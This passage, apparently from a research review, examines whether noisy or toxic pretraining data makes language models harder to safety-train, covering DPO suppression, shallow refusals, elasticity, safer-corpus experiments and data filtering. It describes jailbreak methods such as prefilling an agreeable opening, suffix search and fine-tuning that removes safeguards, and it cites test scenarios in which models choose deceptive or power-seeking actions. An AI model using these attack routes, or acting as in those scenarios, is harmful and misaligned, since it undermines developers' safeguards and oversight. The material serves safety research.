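3. A noisier corpus therefore makes alignment more expensive, or leaves more failures behind.

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) link the recent interest in safer pretraining data to the concern that safety training may remain "shallow and fragile" if it happens only after pretraining.

The first step is well supported for toxic and skewed text, because researchers have changed the training text and seen the output change with it. The second step also has good evidence, though mostly from small or older models. The third step doesn't follow from the first two, because it compares models trained on different corpora, while most of the evidence for the second step comes from studying one model at a time.

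### Four meanings of "harder"

When people say that noise makes a model harder to align, they can mean four different things:

- **More data and compute.** Developers need 20,000 preference pairs to reach a certain rate of toxic answers, when 10,000 would have been enough with a cleaner corpus.
- **More capability lost.** The model becomes equally safe, but its mathematics or general knowledge suffers more along the way.
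- **More failures left.** After identical post-training, the model from the noisier corpus still gives more harmful answers.
- **More fragility.** Two models behave equally well on release, but later training or an unusual prompt undoes the safety of one more easily.

A model could be harder to align in one sense and easier in another. Researchers have most directly measured the failures that remain after post-training and how fragile the trained behaviour is, by giving identical post-training to models pretrained on different corpora. Few have measured how much extra data and compute one model needs, which would require increasing its post-training until the two models behaved equally well.

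Measurements of lost capability often reflect something other than post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added machine-written documents about well-behaved AI systems to a corpus, and average scores on seven benchmarks fell by two to four percentage points. That drop came from changing the corpus, so it doesn't show how much capability a model trained on a noisy corpus loses during post-training.

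### How DPO steered GPT-2 around toxicity

The most detailed evidence for the second step comes from inside a small model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. As the model processes a text, it keeps a running list of numbers, **x**, that represents the text so far. Each layer contains a block that updates this list by adding

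Σᵢ σ(**x** · **k**ᵢ) **v**ᵢ

- **v**ᵢ is one of the block's 4,096 value vectors. Adding it makes certain words more likely to come next.
- **k**ᵢ is the matching key vector, and the product **x** · **k**ᵢ is large when the text so far fits that key.
- σ turns the product into a weight. If the text doesn't fit the key, the weight is close to zero and usually slightly negative.

To find the value vectors that promote toxic words, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations for 561,808 labelled online comments. It identified toxic comments with 94% accuracy. They then selected the 128 value vectors most similar to the direction the classifier had learned. Some of these promoted swearwords, and others words such as "delusional" and "hypocritical". Subtracting one of them from the model's final layer lowered average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 provocative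 prompts.

Lee and colleagues generated 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences for DPO. The model stopped improving after training on about 6,000 pairs. Its average toxicity had fallen to 0.208, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen from 21.7 to 23.3, a small loss of capability.

The toxic value vectors and their keys were almost unchanged. DPO had instead made tiny changes throughout the model, which together shifted **x** away from the toxic keys, so the toxic vectors received less weight. Much of the shift came from value vectors whose weights were slightly negative. DPO had moved these vectors in the opposite direction to the shift, and their negative weights reversed the effect. A small change to the model's weights brought the toxicity back, which confirmed that the model could still produce it.

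This is strong evidence of suppression, but it covers only one method and one small model from 2019. DPO discourages large departures from the original model's probabilities, and Lee and colleagues suspect this is why the changes were so small and spread out. They cite earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning on artificial tasks mainly added "wrappers" in the late layers, so other methods may suppress behaviour differently.

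About 6,000 pairs were enough to cut toxicity by more than half while leaving the toxic vectors in place. Bypassing a behaviour may even take less training than erasing it, in which case shallow post-training would need little training at first, but its effects would be more fragile later.

### Safety in the first few tokens

Post-training can also affect mainly the start of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that safety training in Llama 2 and Gemma models changed the probabilities of the first few tokens much more than those of later ones.

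A likely reason is that changing the first few tokens of an answer is usually enough to produce a refusal. Once an answer begins "I can't help with that", even a base model would probably continue refusing. But if the answer begins by agreeing, the model has had little training in how to stop. Li and colleagues note that attacks that supply an agreeable opening generally work better than those that only manipulate the request. Qi and colleagues propose a fine-tuning method that limits changes to the probabilities of the opening tokens, since safety is harder to circumvent when those stay the same.

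A model can keep writing a harmful answer even when its internal state contains the information needed to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted answers by inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn. The model's activations at those tokens clearly separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation grew as the answers got longer.

Developers can also make safety training deeper without changing the pretraining data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a staged version called Staged-Competence. The researchers measured how strongly each method suppressed each token, up to position 128, in 200 unsafe answers. Across three models, total suppression was about three times as large with the staged version as with standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 9.0 with the staged version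 and 3.3 with standard DPO. The shallowness that Qi and colleagues found therefore depends at least partly on the post-training method.

### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

If post-training only suppresses a behaviour, further training might bring it back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity and derive it from data compression. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it well, because probable tokens need shorter codes. Training on several datasets is then like compressing them together, and the researchers ask what happens to the first two when a third arrives:

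d*γ*₂/d*l* = Θ(*k* · d*γ*₁/d*l*)

- *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ measure how badly the model compresses the pretraining data and the alignment data. Both rise as the third dataset grows.
- *l* is the size of the third dataset divided by the size of the alignment data, and is much smaller than 1.
- *k* is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data, and is much larger than 1.
- Θ means "in proportion to", ignoring constant factors.

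With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 10 billion of alignment data, *k* is 1,000. A little further training would then harm the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. (The paper's printed definition of *γ* has the wrong sign for this reading, but its text makes the intended meaning clear.)

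The theorem treats all three datasets as one collection, in which a dataset's influence depends on its size. In practice, models are trained on the datasets in sequence, and later data has far more influence than its size would suggest. Otherwise, post-training on a thousandth as much data would be unlikely to turn a base model into an assistant. The proof also assumes that the data follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution, which Ji and colleagues call their main theoretical limitation.

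The theorem also has no term for what the text contains. If a developer replaced every insult in the corpus with a polite sentence of the same length, *k* would stay the same. A cleaner corpus would change only what the model drifts back to. That would be a good reason to clean it if models do drift, but it wouldn't reduce the amount of post-training needed initially.

Ji and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each at three points during training. They then trained later versions on answers from earlier ones, and earlier versions on answers from later ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which the researchers interpret as resistance to alignment. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 compared with 0.1721. The later versions had also been trained on everything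 the earlier ones had seen, so their lower loss may only reflect previous exposure to similar answers.

In the second test, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe examples. They did the same with positive, then negative, film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples scored better at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was also faster in larger models, and in versions of the small model TinyLlama pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. But the final training data taught the unwanted behaviour directly, so larger models and those pretrained on more data may just learn faster from any examples.

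Tice and colleagues ran a better test of drift, using harmless data. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on corpora that portrayed AI differently, gave them all the same post-training, and then trained them on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models generally kept the rate of misaligned choices they had at the end of post-training, and none returned to its base model's rate.

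This should have been a favourable setting for elasticity. The models had seen about 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion during SFT, so *k* was roughly 140. Perhaps the models didn't drift because post-training had left little to undo. Its safety examples mostly covered misuse, such as requests for toxic text, while the tests covered deception and power-seeking. The tests also offered only two actions per question, so they could have missed changes in longer answers. The result doesn't rule out elasticity, but it shows that harmless training doesn't always bring back pretrained behaviour.

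### Further training on junk posts

Another approach is to add junk and see whether post-training can repair the damage. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, continued pretraining four models on posts from Twitter/X. In the main experiment, the junk was short, popular posts and the control was long posts that nobody had shared or liked. In another, a GPT model sorted the posts by quality, and conspiracy theories, clickbait and superficial lifestyle posts counted as junk, so this definition mixes junk with false text.

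Each set contained 1.22 million tokens, and training ran for three epochs, followed by SFT. For comparison, the researchers also used random posts and text from C4. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Text used for further pretraining | Science questions, with reasoning | Finding information in long texts | Risk score on harmful requests (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
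| C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Long, unpopular posts | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

The junk posts did the most damage on all three tests. But training on C4 also produced about half of the fall in science scores and half of the rise in risk, which means much of the harm came from continuing to pretrain a finished assistant at all. The drop in performance on long texts was more specific to the posts.

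Most of the wrong answers to science questions came from models that skipped some or all of the reasoning. Training on short posts may have taught the models to write short answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. A model trained on posts chosen only for being short scored 65.2 on the science questions, while one trained on posts that were both short and popular scored 57.2.

Xing and colleagues then tried to repair the model by increasing SFT from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. Further pretraining on clean text helped less than the added SFT.

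| Test | Gap to the original model before repair (points) | Gap after the best repair (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with reasoning | 20.0 | 17.3 |
| Finding information in long texts | 22.9 | 9.0 |
| Risk score on harmful requests | 27.4 | 17.4 |

This comes close to measuring "harder" as needing more data, since even ten times as many examples did not close the gaps. Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage is deeply internalised. The repair data support that conclusion only weakly, especially for safety. All the examples came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and Li and colleagues cite evidence that training on Alpaca can itself make a model less safe. Even the model that went through the SFT without further pretraining had a risk score of 61.4 out of 100. Examples of refusals might have repaired much more of the damage.

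The order of training is a bigger problem for the cost argument. Meta had already post-trained this Llama model, so the junk data came after alignment and may have overwritten it. In ordinary pretraining, junk comes before alignment and is mixed with trillions of other tokens. The researchers acknowledge that this mixing could dilute the junk's effect, and they present their work as a study of continued pretraining.

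The size of the effect also varied widely between models. Junk lowered the science score by 14.9 points relative to the control posts in Llama 3 8B, but by only 4.5 in Qwen2.5 7B and 3.9 in Qwen3 4B. The effect also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. At a tenth of the usual rate, the gap on long texts shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3, although the model also learned less from the posts. The experiment therefore supports caution about updating a finished model with social media posts, but provides little evidence about junk in an ordinary pretraining corpus.

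### What a cleaner corpus would change

None of these studies of shallow post-training shows that a cleaner corpus would make post-training deeper. Lee and colleagues did not compare GPT-2 with a version pretrained on cleaner text, and DPO might have bypassed a behaviour in the same way if the model had learned it from fewer examples. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* suggests that a cleaner corpus could even make post-training less effective, if a model needs some exposure to toxic text to recognise and avoid it.

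Removing harmful text doesn't always remove the harmful ability. *Beyond Safe Data* shows this in an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects. A statement warning that a drug causes heart failure counted as useful, while one naming a drug that someone could use to cause heart failure counted as harmful. Li and colleagues removed all the harmful statements, pretrained a 135-million-parameter model on the rest, and trained it to refuse harmful requests.

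The model refused direct requests, but attacks succeeded 30.6% of the time when attackers supplied the start of the answer and 43.2% of the time after benign fine-tuning. It had apparently learned to reverse the warnings in its training data. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. This problem probably matters more for dangerous knowledge than for insults, because a model can often find a harmful answer by reversing a useful fact but can't easily work out insults from polite text.

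Post-training can also remove most of the effect of a difference between corpora. When Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from a corpus to which they had added documents about well-behaved AI, the base models usually made slightly fewer misaligned choices. This benefit almost disappeared after post-training.

A corpus that improves a model's behaviour may not make that behaviour more robust to later fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues took four models trained on different corpora and fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became misaligned on unrelated topics too, including the model that had behaved best beforehand, and no corpus gave consistent protection.

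## Experiments with safer pretraining data and identical post-training

Since 2023, several teams have pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on different text, then given them roughly the same post-training. The models pretrained on safer data usually ended up safer, sometimes by a wide margin. But most teams added labels, rewritten pages or examples of good behaviour to the corpus rather than only cleaning it, so their results are better evidence about what to put into a corpus than about how much harm noise does.

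### Labels on toxic sentences

The earliest of these experiments used a very small model with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.32 billion tokens. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared standard pretraining with five methods that use an automatic score for each piece of text. For toxicity, Detoxify scored every sentence in a sample of The Pile.

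Conditional training worked best. The researchers put a special token before each sentence, "good" if its toxicity score was low and "bad" otherwise. The model still learned to predict the toxic sentences, but only as text that follows the "bad" token. To get polite text, the researchers started the model's output with the "good" token.

They then had each model write 4,096 texts without any other prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. Discarding the toxic documents reduced toxicity less and moved the model's predictions further from GPT-3's. The researchers used closeness to GPT-3's predictions as a rough measure of general ability.

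Korbak and colleagues also tried adding the labels only during fine-tuning, after standard pretraining. After 1.6 billion tokens of fine-tuning, about half the length of a full pretraining run, this model was still more toxic than the one that had seen labels from the start. This suggests that unlearning toxicity can take a lot of training.

However, the fine-tuning differed from the SFT and preference training used to produce an assistant. DPO on about 6,000 pairs of texts more than halved the toxicity of a larger GPT-2 model. Detoxify both labelled the data and scored the output, so the test would miss any toxicity that the labels missed.

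### Rewriting, refusing and tagging

Maini and colleagues tested a much more elaborate recipe on models with 1.7 billion parameters. Their starting corpus consisted of FineWeb-Edu plus mathematics, programming questions and machine-written textbooks. They used their harm scores, which run from 0 to 5, to decide what to do with each page:

1. Pages with a score of 0 stayed as they were.
2. For pages with a score of 1 to 3, a small Llama model wrote new versions in 12 formats, such as podcasts and classroom lectures. The new text was supposed to keep the facts, explain why the subject is sensitive and contain no sentence that would be harmful on its own. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
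3. Pages with a score of 4 or 5 became dialogues. One speaker makes a harmful request, and the other politely refuses, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative.
4. The Llama model turned these dialogues into articles about the ethics of the request, written like educational web pages. The researchers call this moral education.
5. In the most extensive version, the researchers also inserted a special token, or harm tag, at random positions in unsafe text. The tags amounted to 5% of the text's length, and safe text never contained them.

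The tags make guided decoding possible. While writing, the model keeps several candidate continuations and calculates how likely the harm tag is to come next in each. The procedure discards the half where the tag is most likely, then keeps the most likely continuation among the rest. The model doesn't have to produce the tag, but it must have learned what kind of text the tag appears in.

All the models then went through SFT on ordinary conversations and examples of refusals. The tagged model's SFT data also included some tagged examples, so its post-training differed slightly from that of the others.

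The researchers measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with. Before post-training, it was 44% for the model trained on the raw data and 11% for the one trained with the new recipe. After SFT, all the models looked about equally safe. The differences came back when the researchers fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with nothing harmful in it:

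| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics training | Change from the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Harm tags and guided decoding added | about 8% | about −12 |

A developer who tested these models only after SFT would have seen little reason to prefer one corpus to another. The paper describes the rates at that point as near zero, but also states that mathematics training nearly quadrupled the standard model's rate, which would mean it was about 10% before that training. Either way, the new data mostly helped by making the effects of safety training last longer.

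Training on only the safest pages made the model less safe than training on everything. The two models had almost the same average on nine benchmarks (42.7% and 42.8%), so general ability doesn't explain the difference. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. But the five-point rise is small compared with the gains from the added text, and is not enough to show that filtering generally makes models more fragile.

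The paper also says moral education produced the greatest improvement, but its 5.1 points are the smallest of the three gains from added text. Each step built on the ones before, so the gain from each could have been different in another order. The last step changes both the data and the decoding. Tagging does seem to work much better in pretraining than later, since a model that first saw the tags during SFT had an attack success rate of about 30% after mathematics training.

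The "raw" corpus was also fairly clean, because FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that look educational. None of the models trained on anything like an unfiltered crawl, so the experiment can't show how much worse an ordinary noisy corpus would have been.

### When to introduce the safer text

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, used the same recipe but varied its timing. The 1.7-billion-parameter models began with safe pages only. The researchers introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and other additions from the start, after 20% of the 600 billion training tokens, after 60%, or never.

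The best point in pretraining to start the additions depended on the decoding method. With ordinary sampling, base models and chat models were safest when the additions began after 20% or 60% of pretraining. After further training on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. With guided decoding, starting at the beginning was usually best, probably because the model had longer to learn the harm tag's meaning. One exception was an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply, which models with guided decoding resisted better when the additions began after 20% or 60%.

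The base model trained only on safe pages was the least safe of the four under ordinary sampling. This fits the earlier result but doesn't confirm that removing harmful pages does damage, because the study had no model trained on the raw data. The comparison shows only that safe pages alone were worse than safe pages plus the additions.

Training only on safe data also left the model with less factual knowledge. It answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model that received the additions from the start. The rewritten pages apparently preserved facts that a filter would have removed.

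Sam and colleagues point out that starting earlier also adds more text, so timing and quantity changed together. They doubt that quantity explains the results, because adding more text did not consistently make models safer. They also seem to have pretrained only one model for each starting point, since their error ranges come from repeated sampling and disappear when decoding is deterministic. Small differences between the 20% and 60% models could therefore be due to random variation between training runs.

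### Stories about well-behaved AI

The web contains many stories in which an AI system deceives people or refuses to be switched off, and far fewer in which it behaves well. Together, these stories could give a model a skewed idea of how an AI assistant acts, even though they are neither junk nor toxic. Tice and colleagues tested this by pretraining four of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on different corpora.

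One model trained on an unfiltered version of the corpus. The second model's corpus was filtered with a list of blocked terms to remove most text about AI. This removed 9.3% of the main corpus, which was replaced with other pages from the same source. The remaining two models trained on the unfiltered corpus plus machine-written documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, which made up about 1% of the training tokens. One model's documents showed an AI facing a difficult choice and doing the right thing, while the other's showed it doing the wrong thing.

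The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but not in the other 1,503. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining corpus | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
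|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering clearly helped, but positive examples helped much more. The positive examples' effect on the other scenarios was almost as large, so the model had not just memorised the right answers. The bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over to the other scenarios.

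All four models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. When the models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with positive examples 9%. The gap between these two models had shrunk only to 25 percentage points, from 36 before post-training.

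The safety examples in post-training mostly covered misuse, not deception or power-seeking, so that gap doesn't show that post-training can't fix the problem. A few thousand examples on those subjects might have closed much of the gap, but Tice and colleagues did not try this.

Their oddest result is that, after post-training, the model given extra examples of misaligned AI was less misaligned than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that early exposure to a lot of bad behaviour might make that behaviour easier to target in post-training, an idea they take from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. But adding the bad examples late in pretraining raised misalignment after post-training, so they don't always help. The lower misalignment could also be due to chance, since there was only one training run per corpus.

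Positive examples worked well even when they were added late. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 13.2% if the examples were present throughout pretraining and 15.2% if they appeared only in a short extra stage at the end. The late version used about a tenth as many added tokens, and a developer could apply it to an existing base model without repeating pretraining.

### The last text before post-training

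The last part of pretraining can also affect how long a model keeps what it learns in SFT. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained six copies of it on another 500 million tokens each, using a different data source for each copy. They then gave all six the same SFT on 100,000 examples, including refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 preference pairs.

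After SFT, the models scored within about one point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. DPO then made all of them refuse less often. This was a side effect, since its preference pairs rewarded helpful answers and didn't target safety. The table shows how far the refusal rate fell, in percentage points, for two of the models on three sets of harmful requests.

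| Test | Web text last | Safety text last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe requests) | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

XSTest accounts for about two thirds of the total difference. The advantage also appeared with reinforcement learning. The two models became equally good at finding greatest common divisors, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the model with web text and by 6.1 points in the one with safety text. A different model, Pythia 1B, showed the same pattern under DPO, although its versions were not equally matched at the start.

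The safety text itself contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those answers. Text about how AI systems should behave contained more explicit refusals but gave no consistent protection. The models may therefore benefit from seeing harmful material together with an explanation of what is wrong with it, as in the pages rewritten by Maini and colleagues.

A window of DCLM gave no more protection than the ordinary web text, which was FineWeb-Edu. Both sources had already passed strict quality filters, so the comparison suggests that switching from one good filter to another won't make safety training last longer. It doesn't show what effect a window of spam or abuse would have.

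Lu and colleagues tested whether order matters by training two models on the same DCLM and safety text in opposite orders. Refusal fell by an average of 20.9 points when the safety text came last and 35.9 points when it came first, so 500 million tokens of web text after the safety text were enough to remove the benefit.

The effect also depends on how much training came before. The 500 million tokens of safety text were about 1% of the 49 billion that came before them. When the researchers added the same amount to a version that had already seen 4 trillion tokens, the protection fell to about half a point. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, 1% would be 200 billion tokens, but the entire collection of safety text held only 219 million distinct tokens.

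The model with safety text kept more refusals, but it also turned down more harmless requests, and its average on four general benchmarks was about 0.9 points lower. Scores from a separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were. The result is therefore strong evidence that late pretraining affects how long refusals last, but much weaker evidence that the final model is safer.

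### Safety verdicts inside the text

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues went further than labelling whole pages or sentences and taught a model to check its own writing. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, works as follows:

1. A program divides each document into segments of up to about 100 words, without splitting sentences unless one is too long.
2. A small safety classifier judges each segment, and the program inserts the verdict after it. The verdict is either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category, such as violence.
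3. After an unsafe verdict, the program adds the token that marks the end of a text, so the model learns to stop there.
4. The answers in the SFT data receive verdicts in the same way, starting with one on the user's request.

The resulting model regularly pauses to judge what it has just written. This addresses a weakness of safety training that changes only the first few tokens of a response, because a model that has started a harmful answer can still stop at the next verdict. Maini and colleagues' harm tags appear at random positions, sometimes before the passage they refer to, so they don't teach a model to judge the text it has just produced.

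The main experiment used 1.7-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model with verdicts complied with none of the harmful requests. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it complied with 7% of them, while the standard model and the published model from Maini and colleagues both complied with more than 75%. Guided decoding still left that higher rate above 60%, so a corpus that keeps a model safe after fine-tuning on mathematics may do little against deliberate fine-tuning on harmful examples.

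Because the verdicts also changed the SFT data, this comparison doesn't isolate pretraining. Li and colleagues therefore trained another model with verdicts only in post-training. It recognised 80.4% of unsafe answers, compared with 91.2% for the model with verdicts in both stages, though it raised slightly fewer false alarms. Both models stayed safe after mathematics training, but after training on harmful examples, the model without verdicts in pretraining stopped checking itself much sooner.

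For ordinary fine-tuning, a better post-training method was enough, and changing the pretraining corpus added little. The corpus mattered when someone deliberately tried to remove the safeguards. The gap in recognising unsafe answers also narrowed in larger models, which learned the task better from the limited post-training examples. The largest models tested had 4 billion parameters.

The low attack rates depend on the developer controlling both fine-tuning and use. The researchers mixed about 30 of the original SFT examples into each fine-tuning run and made the model begin every answer with a verdict. Without these two measures, the attack success rate was 20.8% instead of 0% after mathematics training, and 79.5% instead of 7% after training on harmful examples. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can omit both measures.

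In the same paper's experiment with invented drugs, a model trained on rewritten versions of the harmful statements was easier to attack than one trained with those statements filtered out. Attacks that supplied the start of an answer succeeded 43.0% of the time with rewriting, compared with 30.6% for filtering and 7.6% for verdicts. The rewritten statements called the drugs' effects dangerous but probably still revealed which drug caused which effect. Rewriting may therefore work better for insults and prejudice, where the aim is to change an attitude, than for instructions for causing harm.

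### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Filtering has worked more clearly when the aim is to keep a model from learning dangerous facts. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cut a model's accuracy on harmful questions by 33% relative to chance, without losing useful abilities. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. Restoring the missing knowledge through fine-tuning took up to 10,000 training steps in that study, far more than it takes to undo most post-training safeguards. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that this fine-tuning would still cost only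 about $50 in computing time for an attacker who already has suitable data. In their own experiments, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins, especially at larger sizes, but about as well as before on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for about $80 or less, even in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters.

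### Removing text compared with adding it

Adding text or labels was more effective than removing text at changing behaviour in every study that tried both. Labelling documents reduced toxicity more than discarding them, adding positive examples improved AI behaviour more than filtering did, and adding rewritten pages more than offset the harm from training only on safe data. The effect of removal alone ranged from a clear benefit in Tice and colleagues' study to a small loss in Maini and colleagues' study.

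The difference may depend partly on what the model has to recognise after pretraining. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed either whole medical documents or only the medical tokens within documents, then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, with no noticeable rise in refusals of other questions. The model trained without medical documents refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

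So removal can make one part of alignment easier if it is precise enough. Rathi and Radford think this is because the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That wouldn't work for most toxic text. "Your kind should be run out of town" consists entirely of words that also appear in harmless sentences, so the model has to learn what makes the combination hostile.

Much of the added text also closely resembles post-training data. Refusal dialogues, critiques of unsafe answers and stories about a well-behaved AI all show the model what to do, as SFT and DPO normally would. A model pretrained on billions of tokens of such text has in effect had more alignment training than the model it is compared with, even if their post-training was identical. Its advantage therefore supports starting alignment earlier, but doesn't establish that noise in the other model's corpus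 caused the difference.

In Tice and colleagues' experiments, filtering added almost nothing after post-training once the corpus contained the positive examples, so developers could get nearly all the benefit without filtering.

### Savings in post-training

None of these experiments measured how much post-training a better corpus would save, because none kept adding safety examples to the weaker model until it matched the stronger one. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) comes closest. It compares standard pretraining with versions that use synthetic text to give the model a desired character, and varies the share of safety examples in SFT from 0% to 60% while keeping the total number of examples fixed. Attack success rates dropped sharply as soon as SFT included some safety examples, but raising the share above 5% lowered them only modestly further. At every share, the models pretrained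 with the synthetic text were more robust than those pretrained without it.

More safety examples had little effect on two other tests, which measured the model's values and its behaviour in scenarios about AI risk. On these tests, the difference made by the pretraining data persisted. As in the study by Tice and colleagues, this may be partly because the examples mainly targeted attempts to get around refusals.

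In the same study, further training on chemistry texts weakened the values of all the models, including those trained with the synthetic text, and made them easier to attack. Mixing in 5% safety data restored the values and the resistance to attack in every model. A developer who controls all later training may therefore find it easier to repeat some safety examples than to rebuild a pretraining corpus. This does not help when other people fine-tune an open-weight model without the safety data.

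Any saving would also have to outweigh the computation needed to prepare the corpus, which can exceed that needed to pretrain a small model. Maini and colleagues scored their pretraining data with a 7-billion-parameter model. Reading a token takes about a third as many operations per parameter as training on it, so scoring 600 billion tokens would take about 8.4 × 10²¹ operations. Pretraining their 1.7-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 6.1 × 10²¹. Writing 100 billion tokens of new text with an 8-billion-parameter model adds another 1.6 × 10²¹. For a model that uses all of its 500 billion parameters in every prediction, the same scoring would add only about 0.5% to the pretraining computation, and the developer could reuse the scores for later models.

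## Experiments in which toxic text made toxicity easier to remove

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li and colleagues added posts from an abusive forum to the pretraining corpus of small models. This made the base models more toxic, but after steering or DPO they were usually less toxic than models pretrained on clean text alone. If noise made alignment harder, they should have remained more toxic.

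### Why a rare feature is hard to change on its own

A model's activations define a point in a space with many dimensions. A property such as "is written in French", called a feature, often corresponds to one direction in that space. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A space has only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has dimensions, so some features must overlap, and reading one also picks up part of another.

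Li and colleagues measure how badly a feature overlaps with the others by its entanglement:

*E*ᵢ = max |**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ|, taken over all other features *j*

Each **v** is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. An entanglement of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. Three features spread evenly on a flat surface each have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them move until they are 20 degrees apart and the third stays well away from both, the close pair each have an entanglement of 0.94 and the third has 0.17.

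Entanglement matters because changing one feature also changes those that overlap with it. Moving the activations by α along the toxicity direction **t** changes the reading of another feature **u** by α(**t** · **u**). If the cosine between them is 0.8 and **u** stands for informal language, pushing the model away from toxicity also pushes it away from informal language, by 80% as much.

Li and colleagues trained tiny models with four dimensions on sequences from three artificial sources to see how entanglement depends on the training data. The sources contained 12 features in total. With *N* features in *M* dimensions, at least one feature must have an entanglement of √((*N* − *M*)/((*N* − 1)*M*)) or more, which is 0.43 here. The researchers varied how much data one source supplied and trained ten models for each amount. When that source was rare, its features were more entangled than the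 other features. As it became more common, the entanglement of its features fell towards the average for the others, about 0.8.

Li and colleagues infer that toxicity is badly entangled in a model trained on filtered text because the model has seen so little toxic text. The toy experiment supports the premise that rarity increases entanglement, but it doesn't explain their later finding that too much toxic text is a problem in larger models.

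### Adding 4chan posts to C4

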